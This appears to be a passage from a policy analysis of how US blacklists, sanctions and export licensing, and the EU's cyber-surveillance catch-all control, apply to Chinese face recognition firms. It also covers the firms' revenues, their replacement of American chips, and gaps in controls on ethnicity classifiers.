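The 50% affiliates rule was in force for only about six weeks. On 10 November 2025 BIS suspended it until 9 November 2026 as part of a trade deal in which China suspended its own new export controls on rare earths, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027 without giving a reason. As of early December 2026, the rule has not been repealed but has no effect, so exporters need only check whether the company they deal with is itself listed.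 The rule will return in January unless BIS extends the suspension again.

### What listed firms can still do

When BIS announced the December 2024 listings, the agency's head said the aim was to ensure that "U.S. technology is not used to enable human rights violations" (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Adds 8 Entities to the Entity List*, 2024). That aim is limited, because a listed company can still sell its own products to anyone, at home or abroad. Nepal's police can still buy Uniview cameras, as they did in 2016. The Entity List doesn't stop an American shop from buying a Hikvision camera either, although other US rules restrict those sales.

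A listed firm can also keep producing with parts it bought before the listing, and BIS let shipments already on their way in October 2019 go through. The firm can switch suppliers too. Hikvision and Dahua said some chips would be hard to replace, but that they could find substitutes for most American components with little effect on performance. Companies have an obvious interest in telling investors that, and outsiders can't easily check the claim because supply chain data are opaque.

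The list mostly doesn't restrict software that anyone can download, because the export regulations generally don't apply to published software. A listed company can download an open face recognition model or a public set of labelled faces like anyone else. In January 2025, BIS created a control category for the weights of some advanced AI models, but it excluded published weights. BIS abolished the category in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

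BIS has long treated an export as the transfer of goods, software or technology. A Chinese company that rents time on a server abroad receives a service, not a controlled item, so Amazon could lawfully sell cloud services to Hikvision and Dahua while both were on the Entity List.

The November 2026 rule closes part of this gap. It requires a licence to ship advanced AI chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12,000,000, roughly that of 760 Nvidia H100 chips, and operators can't avoid it by splitting the work between linked data centres. The rule also covers transfers within a foreign country, including some changes of use after delivery. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote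 Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule's target as remote access through data centres in third countries.

This rule is about who can train very large AI models. It applies to Chinese companies whether or not they are on the Entity List, and human rights are not part of the test. Camera management software runs on ordinary servers, so Amazon's services to Hikvision and Dahua probably remain legal. Training an ethnicity classifier on top of an existing model also takes a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to train a very large model.

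### Lists that restrict money

The Treasury keeps a separate list of companies that it links to China's military or surveillance industry, and Americans may not buy or sell their publicly traded shares. The ban began with an order by President Trump in November 2020, and President Biden's revised version of June 2021 covered Hikvision and Huawei. On 10 December 2021 the Treasury added SenseTime, days before the company planned to sell shares in Hong Kong.

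The Treasury gave more specific reasons than BIS had. It said that a SenseTime subsidiary had developed face recognition that could determine ethnicity, with a focus on Uyghurs, and it cited the patent application that mentions beards and sunglasses. It also named SenseTime Group Limited rather than the Beijing company. SenseTime rejected the accusations, postponed the share sale and completed it later that month without American investors. The ban can raise a company's cost of capital, but it doesn't stop non-American investors, and it has little effect on a firm with no traded shares.

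The Pentagon keeps a separate list of Chinese military companies, and the June 2026 version names 188 entities, including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent (Jamison, 2026, *War Department Adds 188 Entities to Chinese Military Companies List*). The list mainly bars the Pentagon from doing business with them and warns other companies against doing so. Because the legal test is a company's links to China's military, a firm could drop every product that profiles Uyghurs and still belong on the list.

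The strongest financial measure is a blocking sanction, which puts a company on the Treasury's Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) List, freezes its American assets and forbids Americans to deal with it. It can also expose foreign firms to penalties if their dealings with the company pass through the US financial system. The Global Magnitsky Act allows the Treasury to impose such sanctions for human rights abuses. In May 2022, news outlets reported that the Biden administration was considering them for Hikvision, which had earned 27 per cent of its 2021 revenue abroad. The company told The Wire China (2022) that any sanction should rest on "credible evidence and due process".

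Bateman (2022), in *U.S. Sanctions on Hikvision Would Dangerously Escalate China Tech Tensions*, urged the administration to drop the idea of adding Hikvision to the SDN List, even though it "arguably has the worst human rights record" of any well-known Chinese technology company. Only 332 Chinese people and organisations were on the list in March 2022, most of them for dealings with other sanctioned countries, and none was a global technology brand. Bateman argued that blocking Hikvision could cripple it, so Beijing would probably retaliate, perhaps by freezing an American company's assets in China. Congress would then demand the same treatment for Dahua, SenseTime, Megvii and others, and companies on both sides would start cutting ties in advance. Bateman doubted that any of this would change China's policy in Xinjiang, and instead proposed tightening export controls on products such as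 business software and "smart" heavy equipment, which are harder to divert because they need continuing support from their makers.

In *The Case for Applying Global Magnitsky Sanctions Against Hikvision*, published in The National Interest, Georgetown University analyst Dahlia Peterson argued that earlier measures had achieved too little. The Treasury had already sanctioned Xinjiang officials, the regional police and the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps under the Magnitsky Act, but these sanctions were largely symbolic because the targets had little business with the United States. Hikvision, by contrast, had a great deal to lose abroad, especially if US allies also imposed sanctions.

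Peterson accepted that other Chinese companies could take Hikvision's place in Xinjiang, and proposed warning them publicly that they might be next. Bateman feared this same sequence. They disagree about whether the threat would make other suppliers back away before it provoked Beijing into a wider economic fight, and no close precedent existed to settle the question. Bateman is more convincing on Xinjiang, where the state is the customer and can support its suppliers. Peterson's case is stronger for sales to third countries, which the Entity List doesn't restrict. A police force in Nepal or Peru would find it hard to pay a company that international banks refuse to deal with, though it could still buy from a Chinese rival that wasn't under sanctions.

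In March 2023 the two leaders of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Michael McCaul and Gregory Meeks, formally asked the Treasury to consider sanctions on Hikvision (Roll Call, 2023). Export Compliance Daily's *Treasury Declined Request to Sanction Hikvision, Lawmakers Say* (2024) reports that McCaul told a hearing the Treasury had declined by January 2024. Another Republican, Andy Barr, called the Treasury's reply a "perfunctory letter" and promoted a bill that would make the department explain to Congress every year why it had not blocked companies like Hikvision.

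## What blacklisting did to the firms' sales and technology

Chinese firms on the Entity List earned 58% less revenue than they otherwise would have, according to *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026). But Hikvision, which BIS listed in October 2019 along with Dahua, earned 60% more revenue in 2025 than in 2019, and Dahua earned 25% more.

These findings are compatible because the average firm in the study is far smaller than Hikvision, and BIS cites military modernisation rather than surveillance as its reason for most Chinese listings.

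### The average listed firm

Albertson and colleagues work at MITRE, an American nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government. They took company accounts for 2012 to 2024 from Orbis, a commercial database. Orbis had some financial data on 660 of the 1,227 Chinese firms on the Entity List. Only 149 had enough for the analysis, which required at least three years of accounts after listing.

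BIS added these firms in different years, so the study uses a version of difference-in-differences that handles staggered dates. For firms that BIS listed in year *g*, the effect in a later year *t* is

effect = (listed firms' average change from *g* − 1 to *t*) − (weighted average change among firms still unlisted in *t*)

BIS doesn't pick firms at random, so each unlisted firm gets a weight of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), where *p* is the estimated probability that BIS would list a firm with its characteristics. A firm with *p* = 0.5 gets a weight of 1, and a firm with *p* = 0.1 gets about 0.11, so the unlisted firms that most resemble the listed ones count the most.

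Over the five years after listing, revenue was on average 58% lower than expected from the comparison, cash 51% lower, total assets 36% lower and employment 33% lower. All four differences were statistically significant. The damage grew with time. Revenue was 35% lower after one year and 82% lower after five, though the five-year figure comes only from firms that BIS listed before 2020.

The study found no significant effect on the solvency ratio, a measure of a firm's ability to carry its debts. Blacklisted firms shrank but didn't appear any closer to bankruptcy. This is partly because the sample excluded any firm that collapsed within three years of being blacklisted. The study also found no significant change in profit, but it used the logarithm of profit, which is undefined for losses, so it probably left out loss-making years.

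Blacklisting restricts which parts firms can buy, so such a large drop in their sales is a little surprising. Albertson and colleagues offer three explanations: products got worse without American components, customers took the listing as a warning, or firms couldn't make enough to fill their orders. They can't distinguish among them with their data.

They also compared firms within industries, matching each listed firm to a similar unlisted one and redrawing the matches many times. Revenue fell in every industry, and soonest in electronics and computers, the industries closest to camera making. Only computer firms showed a clear fall in employment, and costs rose at electronics firms. These industry results are less certain. Their error bands show how much the estimate moves when the comparison firms change, and are not ordinary confidence intervals.

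Two problems could make the losses look bigger than they were. A listed firm may move business to a new company that isn't on the list, and the study's data would not show this. The old firm's revenue would then fall even though its owners had lost nothing. Customers may also have switched to unlisted rivals in the comparison group.

### A second study with much smaller effects

Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, studied manufacturing and information technology firms on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges from 2015 to 2022. They matched each firm on the Entity List with an unlisted firm of similar productivity, capital per worker, state ownership and government subsidy. In the year of listing, total assets fell by about 6%, and income didn't change significantly. When they switched to the same type of estimator Albertson and colleagues used, the fall in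 assets was no longer significant.

Part of the gap comes from timing, since Hayakawa and Yang followed firms only until the year after listing. But Albertson and colleagues found that revenue was already down 35% after one year, so timing can't explain the whole gap.

The choice of firms probably matters more. Companies with traded shares tend to be larger and can raise money more easily. Government subsidies to the blacklisted ones also rose by about 23%, with the increase concentrated among firms for which BIS presumes it will deny licences. Firms whose licences BIS reviews case by case built up inventories instead. Hayakawa and Yang also counted every company in a blacklisted firm's group as blacklisted, which would dilute any effect because the restrictions don't automatically extend to affiliates.

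Hikvision and Dahua both trade in Shenzhen, so they belong to the population that Hayakawa and Yang studied. They can't have had much influence on the other study. Its blacklisted firms had average revenue of about 700 million Chinese yuan before they were blacklisted, with a standard deviation of 534 million. Hikvision's revenue in 2018 was 49.8 billion yuan, and adding that one year to the data would have pushed the standard deviation above 1.7 billion. So the study must have left each firm out or capped its figures.

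### What the surveillance firms' accounts show

Amounts in the table are in billions of RMB. Dahua's 2018 figures, its 2024 profit and Hikvision's 2018 overseas revenue are calculated from published growth rates. The table shows overseas revenue only for Hikvision.

| Company | Year | Total revenue | Overseas revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hikvision | 2018 | 49.84 | 14.2 | 11.35 |
| | 2019 | 57.66 | 16.24 | 12.41 |
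| | 2022 | 83.17 | – | 12.84 |
| | 2024 | 92.50 | – | 11.98 |
| | 2025 | 92.51 | 27.22 | 14.20 |
| Dahua | 2018 | 23.66 | – | 2.53 |
| | 2019 | 26.15 | – | 3.19 |
| | 2020 | 26.47 | – | 3.90 |
| | 2022 | 30.57 | – | – |
| | 2024 | 32.18 | – | 2.91 |
| | 2025 | 32.74 | – | 3.86 |
| SenseTime | 2021 | 4.70 | – | −17.18 |
| | 2023 | 3.41 | – | −6.49 |
| | 2025 | 5.01 | – | −1.78 |

Hikvision's totals come from its *2019 Annual Report* (2020), its *2024 Annual Report* (2025) and the results it published in April (Hikvision, 2026). Dahua's totals come from Dahua Technology (2020), Security World's *Dahua Technology 2020 Annual Report* and Stock Analysis' *Zhejiang Dahua Technology Income Statement*. Its latest profit figure comes from Quartr's *Zhejiang Dahua Technology Co. (002236) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026).

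Hikvision might have grown faster without the blacklist, but it is possible to check whether a 58% loss is plausible. If Hikvision's 2025 revenue was 58% below what it would have been, it would otherwise have earned

92.51 ÷ (1 − 0.58) ≈ RMB 220 billion

For the listing to have cut Hikvision's sales by 58%, the company would otherwise have had to grow by 25% every year from 2019. It grew by 19% in 2018 and 16% in 2019, and companies usually find it harder to keep up such rates as they get bigger. The listing may have reduced Hikvision's sales, but almost certainly not by that much.

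Overseas revenue is the most relevant figure for sales to police forces outside China. Security Informed reported that Hikvision's overseas revenue rose by 14.43% in 2019 to RMB 16.24 billion. By 2025 it was RMB 27.22 billion, 68% higher, and its share of total revenue had gone from 28% to 29%. The true increase may be larger, because the 2025 figure covers only what Hikvision calls its main business and may leave out foreign sales of newer lines such as smart home devices. Hikvision described growth in emerging markets as particularly strong. Dahua wrote in its 2021 annual report that overseas sales "have increased continuously".

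Hikvision's profits show more strain, falling from 23% of revenue in 2018 to 15% in 2025. Research and development spending rose from 9.0% to 12.7% of revenue over the same period, which would account for about half the fall. Expensive replacement parts are a less likely cause, since Hikvision's gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of products) was 49% in the first quarter of 2026. Dahua's profit rose slightly, from 11% to 12% of revenue.

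SenseTime is harder to judge because its audited figures in the table start two years after it was blacklisted. The research firm PitchBook estimated its 2019 revenue at about $750 million, or roughly RMB 5.2 billion, but that is more than the audited figure for 2021, so the estimate is a poor baseline. SenseTime's *Annual Report 2025* shows revenue falling by more than a quarter from 2021 to 2023 and then recovering to a record. By then the company was selling large AI models and computing services as well as face recognition, so the recovery is weak evidence of how its police business did. SenseTime did keep foreign customers, and reported repeat orders for computer vision from Southeast Asia, Northeast Asia and the Middle East.

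### Other things that happened at the same time

Even the slowdowns in these accounts have causes that compete with the blacklist.

The pandemic began about three months after the October 2019 listings. Dahua's revenue grew by only 1.2% in 2020 and then by 24% in 2021. This looks more like customers postponing orders for a year than a lasting shortage of parts.

Chinese government budgets explain Hikvision's later slowdown better than the blacklist does. The company's revenue grew by an average of 13% a year from 2019 to 2022, the first three years of the blacklist. Growth then slowed to 7% in 2023, 3.5% in 2024 and almost nothing in 2025. The first risk Hikvision named in its 2024 report was the domestic economy, including changes in government spending and property investment. Local governments and property developers buy a lot of cameras. In 2024, for the first time, overseas sales and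 newer lines such as robots together brought in more than Hikvision's core business in China.

The blacklist could still have contributed, since Albertson and colleagues found that losses build up over the years. A company writing to shareholders also has reasons to blame the economy rather than its own supply problems.

Unlike the Entity List, purchasing bans in the United States and elsewhere directly took customers away from the firms. Hikvision decided to leave the American camera market mainly because of those bans. Attributing every lost foreign sale to the Entity List therefore overstates its effect. Growth in other regions can also hide the loss of the American market in total overseas sales.

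In October 2022, BIS put Dahua, but not Hikvision, under a stricter rule on foreign-made chips, which allows a rough comparison between the two camera makers. If the rule did serious damage, Dahua should have fallen further behind Hikvision afterwards.

| Revenue growth | Hikvision | Dahua | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2022 | 44% | 17% | 27 points |
| 2022 to 2025 | 11% | 7% | 4 points |

Instead the gap narrowed, so there is no sign in these numbers that the stricter rule cost Dahua much revenue. But two companies are far too few for a proper test, and Hikvision's slump at home may have hidden some harm to Dahua.

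Uniview might be a better comparison because it sold similar cameras and wasn't added to the list until December 2024, but it could have picked up orders that its rivals lost.

### Replacing American parts

In late 2019, many people expected the loss of American chips to do much more damage than it did. The title of The China Project's *‘Apocalyptic’* quotes one Chinese AI executive's description of the listings. Almost all the listed firms needed AI chips from American companies such as Nvidia and Ambarella, and the article called their stockpiles "only a temporary solution". It also predicted that the firms would have trouble raising money and keeping their best researchers.

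The stockpiles gave the firms more time. In May 2020 a SenseTime board member said that the company had "a sufficient level of hardware reserve", but SenseTime wouldn't say how long the reserve would last. Hikvision's 2019 accounts are also consistent with stockpiling. Its profit rose by 9% that year, but its cash from operations fell by 15%, as happens when a company pays for parts it hasn't used yet. Customers who pay late have the same effect, so this is only weak evidence of stockpiling.

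Some firms probably also kept buying American chips indirectly. In *Banned, But Not Broken*, Hawkins (2020) quoted an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group who believed that some listed companies were buying from "unofficial resellers" abroad. Others pointed to the 25% rule on American content, which allows the sale of some foreign-made products. The Entity List didn't require investors to sell their stakes in SenseTime, and Hawkins found no major American investor that had done so.

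Over the longer run, Chinese suppliers have taken over part of the business. Liu, Ruan and Zheng (2025), in an early draft of *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, found that in the days around a blacklisting, shares in the blacklisted firms' American suppliers fell relative to the market and shares in their Chinese suppliers rose. Investors evidently expected Chinese firms to take the orders. The Chinese suppliers' profits later grew, while those of the American suppliers declined. A study by Crosignani and colleagues for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, summarised by Albertson and colleagues, likewise found that Chinese firms replaced lost American suppliers with new ones in China and third countries.

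SenseTime, which BIS tried to cut off from American chips, is the clearest example of a surveillance firm turning to Chinese ones. It now works with more than a dozen chip suppliers, including Huawei, Hygon and Cambricon, according to its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2025*. Huawei and Cambricon are also on the Entity List. SenseTime says it trained one of its AI models entirely on Chinese hardware, and it is now helping to export Chinese chips by setting up a computing cluster that uses them in Saudi Arabia.

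American chips are still in use, however. The same announcement cites a speed test on the A800, a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market and that came under US export controls in October 2023. SenseTime or a partner may have bought the chips lawfully before then, and the Entity List covers only part of the SenseTime group. The December 2022 contract in Hainan province for Hikvision equipment with Uyghur detection also specified Nvidia chips.

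Chips are easier to replace in cameras than in the systems used to train large AI models. A camera that detects and matches faces can run on fairly modest chips, which firms in China, Taiwan and elsewhere make. Training a large model takes thousands of the most advanced processors. This may be why Huawei, which also makes smartphones that depend on leading chips, suffered more than Hikvision. Hayakawa and Yang describe a significant blow to Huawei's sales and profits after the sanctions. The US also applied stricter rules to Huawei.

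### Whether listed firms invent less

Researchers disagree about whether blacklisting slows or speeds up the firms' innovation. In the World Bank study *Technological Decoupling?*, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) found that it slows innovation. They identified 182 listed firms among about 28,000 Chinese firms that regularly file patents. They then compared firms that BIS listed between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted firms in the same sector that had a similar patent history. Listing reduced patent applications by 9.9%. When they weighted each patent by how often later patents cited it, the fall was 14.0%.

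The whole decline in patenting came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. Firms without such ties filed more patents after listing. Listed firms then had fewer American inventors per patent and more from places such as Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. This suggests that the firms mainly lost access to people and know-how rather than chips.

Total patents fell less among the most innovative tenth of firms in each industry. Hikvision, which held 12,981 patents at the end of 2025, is very likely in that group. But these firms cut their international patent applications as much as the rest did. That could mean they had fewer good inventions, or that they saw less point in protecting inventions in markets they were losing.

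Several other studies suggest the opposite. Liu and colleagues found that listed firms increased both research spending and patent filings. Hayakawa and Yang also review three papers from 2024. Anwar and colleagues and Shen and colleagues each found more innovation on at least one measure, while Hu and colleagues found higher research spending relative to a firm's size but little or no change in patents.

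Much of the disagreement comes from what each study measures. Several papers divide research spending by total assets, and this ratio can rise without any new research. Suppose a firm spends 10 on research and has assets of 100. If its assets fall by 6%, as Hayakawa and Yang estimated, and its spending stays the same, the ratio rises from 10% to 10.6%. Their separate results for assets and research spending are close to this example, with lower assets and no significant change in spending. Patents are a different outcome, since a firm can spend as much on research as before and produce fewer patents.

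The comparison group also matters, because BIS tends to list technologically ambitious firms that may have been raising their research budgets anyway. Hikvision spent 7.6% of its revenue on research in 2017 and 9.0% in 2018, before it was listed. Comparing Hikvision with an ordinary Chinese manufacturer would make the blacklist appear to have caused a rise that had already begun. Hikvision may also have anticipated sanctions. It describes its increased research spending since 2018 as a response to a worsening environment abroad.

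Finally, the studies cover different firms and years. The World Bank study includes firms that BIS listed as early as 2013, when listings were rare, and it has only about two years of patent data after the October 2019 listings. The firms in Hayakawa and Yang's study were listed between 2018 and 2022 and were getting more subsidies.

Listed firms probably kept spending about as much on research as they would have without the listing, and those that had relied on American colleagues got somewhat less out of that research. This would do little to stop a firm from building an ethnicity classifier, because that requires no new invention.

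### Revenue is a poor guide to ethnicity functions

None of these studies measured whether firms sold fewer ethnicity functions or whether police used them less. Hikvision's revenue combines sales of warehouse robots, shop cameras and face terminals at checkpoints. An ethnicity setting may add nothing to a camera's price, so Hikvision could put it in every product or remove it from all of them without visibly changing its accounts.

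A more useful study would count the police tenders that require ethnicity recognition each year, before and after October 2019, and record which firm won each one. IPVM's list of 12 tenders ends that month, and nobody has published a comparable count for the years since. The purchasing records that C4ADS studied continue into 2026. Sorting them by year and supplier would show whether blacklisted firms lost this business and other firms took it over.

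## Export licences for facial recognition technology

The Entity List restricts what a named company can receive. Product licensing instead requires exporters to get permission for any item described on a government's control list, whoever made it. This should work better against ethnic profiling than a blacklist, because a control list could describe the profiling function itself. But neither the United States nor the European Union has a list entry for facial recognition. The US government proposed one in July 2024 and had not adopted it two years later. The EU relies on a catch-all control whose conditions most police camera systems probably don't meet.

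### From the control list to the licence

An American company that wants to export a fingerprint identification system for police first classifies it by finding the matching entry on the Commerce Control List, the American list of dual-use items. The entry is 3A981, which also covers polygraphs and electronic tags that track prisoners' locations. Each entry lists a reason for control, which for 3A981 is crime control, and a chart shows which countries require a licence for that reason. If the customer's country is one of them, the company applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and describes the buyer and the intended use. BIS generally looks favourably on applications for most crime control items unless there is civil disorder at the destination or a risk that someone will use the item to violate human rights (BIS, 2024).

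The company classifies the product itself, so accurate classification depends largely on how clear the entry is and how careful the company is. Mistakes about what the rules cover can be expensive. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes the case of Applied Materials, whose staff used the wrong test to decide whether chipmaking machines assembled in South Korea fell under American rules. Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million, which was twice the value of the sales and the most the law allows.

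In October 2020, BIS's *Amendment to Licensing Policy for Items Controlled for Crime Control Reasons* extended human rights review to almost all licence applications, including those for items controlled for reasons other than crime control. BIS listed censorship, surveillance, detention and excessive force as examples of what it looks for. It could therefore refuse to license the export of a controlled processor to a police data centre because of what the police do there.

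However, the 2020 policy change added nothing to the control list. Exporters don't apply for licences they don't need, so BIS has no application to refuse. Face recognition software has no entry of its own on the list, so the policy mostly doesn't affect it.

### Why the entry is hard to write

A phone that unlocks by facial recognition compares the face in front of it with one stored template. A programmer can turn the same software into a watchlist system by repeating that comparison for each of the thousands of faces on the list.

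An export control entry for all face-matching software would cover the software that unlocks phones, cars and office doors. If the entry covered only surveillance software, it would have to define surveillance by the product's intended use, and a developer can truthfully describe a general face-matching engine as an access control product.

Facial recognition systems are also hard to control because they are modular. BIS lists the main components as cameras, data storage, processing computers and the software that models faces. Police can buy each from a different supplier, and only the software is specific to facial recognition. A control-list entry that covers only complete systems lets exporters ship the parts separately, while one that covers every part also restricts the cameras and servers that banks and shops buy. The usual compromise is to control only parts "specially designed" for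 the system, which leaves out most of the hardware.

Companies raised these problems in 2020, when BIS asked the public about controlling surveillance technology. Half of the 22 comments favoured controls on end uses and end users over new list entries. Exporters argued that the items are widely available, and that a list entry would be too broad and soon out of date. Commenters noted that carmakers were developing keyless entry and ignition that recognise the driver's face. Others pointed out that some governments use face recognition to follow individuals and link their movements to files containing fingerprints, iris scans and DNA.

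As exporters argued, it is hard to write a good control-list entry for facial recognition technology. But a control on end users only works if the seller knows who the end user is, and the technology is often sold through an integrator or distributor.

### What the United States proposed in 2024

BIS proposed both kinds of control. The first part of the proposal would add "facial recognition systems" to entry 3A981 and extend the related software entry, 3D980, to face recognition software specially designed for "analysis and matching of voice, fingerprints, or facial features".

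In its explanation, BIS called the control narrowly tailored and said it targeted systems "specially designed for mass-surveillance and crowd scanning". The proposed entries don't contain that phrase. Instead, they limit the control by excluding software that only detects people or objects, and products that check whether someone may open a phone or enter a building.

Software that compares one suspect's photograph with a file of mugshots doesn't scan crowds, so it seems to fall outside the target that BIS described. But the entry appears to require a licence for it, because it identifies people and doesn't control access to anything. An exporter would have to follow the entry, since that is the part that would become law.

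BIS's draft control might not cover an ethnicity classifier sold on its own. BIS justified the control partly by the danger that governments will use face recognition to infer ethnicity or religion. But a standalone classifier analyses facial features without matching them to anybody, so its seller could argue that it isn't face recognition. The draft would cover a package that does both, because of the matching. Its wording therefore covered ordinary face recognition, which police can repurpose, more reliably than ethnicity classification, the one function made for ethnic profiling.

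The second part of the proposal would restrict exports to "foreign-security end users", which BIS defined as bodies with the authority to "arrest, detain, monitor, search, or use force", from national police headquarters down to a municipal bureau. The definition also covers private contractors that do such work, as well as data centres, forensic laboratories, prisons and labour camps. It excludes civilian fire, ambulance and rescue services. Exporters would need a licence for any item on the Commerce Control List that they knew was going to such an end user. Goods not on the list would remain exempt from this requirement.

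This part would apply only in countries under an American arms embargo (Country Group D:5, which includes China) and in those under a broader American embargo or designated by the United States as sponsors of terrorism (Group E). BIS would review applications case by case and normally refuse a licence where it saw an unacceptable risk of abuse. It expected the whole proposal to produce fewer than 200 licence applications. The low number may mean that few American companies make such sales, or that BIS thought many would drop the sale rather than apply.

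The third part concerns support that people provide. An American engineer can tune a Chinese-made system for a foreign police force without exporting an American product. BIS proposed to require a licence for such support, but only if it had named the police force on the Entity List with a new footnote. It left the names to a later rule, so at first the requirement would have applied to nobody.

### Comments on the proposal

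Some industry groups told BIS that the rules would backfire because foreign agencies would buy the same technology from other countries while American companies struggled to comply, the news site CyberScoop reported. Trade data support the claim about foreign buyers, who have many other sellers to choose from. American firms made only about 13% of the face recognition deals that Beraja and colleagues counted.

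The argument is weaker for parts such as chips. The rule on security end users would have covered any American chip on the control list, even a cheap one, if the exporter knew that Chinese police would get it. The C4ADS studies suggest that Chinese buyers still want some of those chips.

Ten civil society groups supported the proposal in joint comments that Human Rights Watch (2024) published, but they asked BIS to extend the rule on security end users to nearly every country in Group D, which also includes countries that Washington lists for other security reasons. They cited Kyrgyzstan, where a police command centre is expanding its use of face recognition and the government has agreed to share data with Russia. The proposed rule would not have covered Kyrgyzstan's police because the country isn't in D:5.

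They also asked for a new entry on "remote biometric identification", to include people's gait, eyes and voice. One of their examples was Russian software that supposedly detects race. But they defined the category as picking one person out of a larger set, which race detection doesn't do. Their wording might miss an ethnicity classifier for the same reason BIS's did.

### A proposal that dropped off the agenda

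BIS has not adopted the proposal or, as far as the public record shows, withdrawn it. At the end of 2024, BIS still planned to turn it into a final rule, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024). In the next agenda, the proposal's title no longer appeared among the proposed or final rules, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025).

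The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported that a proposed rule to add and remove crime control items was withdrawn in that agenda. This was probably not the face recognition rule, because the description better fits a separate entry in the 2024 agenda, "Crime Controls for Human Rights Concerns on the Commerce Control List". The firm's summary of the July 2026 agenda listed a companion rule on military and intelligence agencies as still pending, but did not list any face recognition rule as pending, completed or withdrawn.

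On 25 August 2026, six members of Congress from both parties urged the Commerce Department to complete its export controls on facial recognition. Their letter confirms that American companies can still export face recognition systems for domestic surveillance to security agencies in countries of concern (Office of Sen. Ron Wyden, 2026). The lawmakers wanted to require licences for exports to security agencies in all but a short list of trusted countries. They also asked BIS to control tools that "sort individuals by demographic traits such as race, sex, or ethnicity". That wording would cover an ethnicity classifier sold on its own, which makes it the most direct proposal so far for controlling ethnic classification itself.

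A human rights control on facial recognition exports looks unlikely to become law soon. Miller & Chevalier describe the US Bureau of Industry and Security as relatively inactive from the start of 2025 to mid-2026, with high staff turnover and slower licensing. The administration's AI plan of July 2025 calls for exporting American AI, from chips to applications, to every country willing to join an American-led alliance. A human rights control could coexist with that plan, but officials whose job is to promote AI exports have little reason to adopt one quickly.

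### The European catch-all

The control list in the EU's dual-use law, Regulation 2021/821, includes several surveillance products, such as phone interception equipment, internet monitoring systems and the software that governments use to break into devices. It doesn't include facial recognition, but Article 5, a catch-all control for unlisted "cyber-surveillance items", might cover it.

To count as a cyber-surveillance item, a product must be "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons" through data from information and telecommunication systems. The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024) explain how exporters should read these words. The guidelines are also a European Commission recommendation, so they aren't binding.

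"Specially designed" means that covert surveillance was the main purpose of the product's development, even if the product has other uses. Surveillance with a visible camera can still be covert if the operator uses the data for something other than the purpose people know about. For example, police might use a camera with a crime prevention sign to record who attends a mosque. But if they chose this use after the sale, the system can still fall outside Article 5, because "specially designed" depends on what the developer intended.

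The rule does not cover ordinary cameras, including high-resolution ones that film people in public, because they don't collect data from an information system. It could cover face recognition software that can monitor or analyse stored video, but only after a careful check of whether its makers designed it for covert surveillance. A whole system that combines cameras with AI "could potentially" be covered too. The emphasis on stored images makes it unclear how far the rule covers live watchlist alerts.

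If a product does meet the definition, there are two ways it can come to need a licence:

- **The authority acts.** It tells the exporter that the product is or may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. The exporter then needs a licence.
- **The exporter finds out.** If its own checks make it aware that the product is intended for such a use, it must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence.

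"Aware" means positive knowledge, so a mere possibility of misuse isn't enough. But exporters have to take steps to learn about the customer and the intended use. The guidelines list warning signs, such as marketing that mentions covert surveillance or a customer with obvious ties to a repressive government. Discrimination is among the harms exporters should consider. Findings by UN bodies help to show that a violation is serious, so the UN human rights office's assessment of Xinjiang would carry weight.

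American law is stricter than EU law with exporters who overlook warning signs about their customers. In 2025 BIS alleged that the software company Cadence had "reason to know" that a customer was an alias for a blacklisted Chinese military university. Miller & Chevalier put Cadence's combined civil and criminal penalties and forfeitures at $140 million. Under Article 5, a European exporter that had the same kind of clues about its customer's plans, but no positive knowledge, might not have to notify its government.

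The EU's AI Act bans some kinds of biometric categorisation inside the Union, but it does not itself regulate exports.

### One sale under both systems

Suppose a company wants to sell a police command centre in Kyrgyzstan a video analytics package with 500 ordinary cameras, software that matches faces against a watchlist, and a separate module that labels people's ethnicity. The buyer isn't on the Entity List, and nothing in the package needs a licence for another reason, such as encryption.

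| Part | American exporter today | American exporter under the 2024 proposal | European exporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watchlist software | No licence | Licence | Licence only if the software counts as cyber-surveillance and the authority requires one |
| Ethnicity module | No licence | Unclear, because it doesn't match faces | Same test as the watchlist software |
| Ordinary cameras | No licence | No licence | No licence |

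The American company can ship the whole package today without a licence, unless BIS tells it that it needs one. BIS has been able to do this on human rights grounds since March 2023, as Morrison Foerster's *The Department of Commerce Enhances Focus on Human Rights* explains. But BIS has to notice the sale first. Exporters file electronic data with the government on large shipments like this one, but only a licence application would describe how the police plan to use the equipment.

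Whether the European company has a duty to notify its national authority depends largely on what the police put in writing. If the tender asks for an alarm whenever a member of a certain minority appears, the company has something close to positive knowledge and should notify the authority, provided that the software meets the definition. If the tender asks for "public safety analytics" and the police switch on the ethnicity module a year later, the company probably had no duty to notify. This is perverse because a police force can get the equipment more easily by not disclosing its plans.

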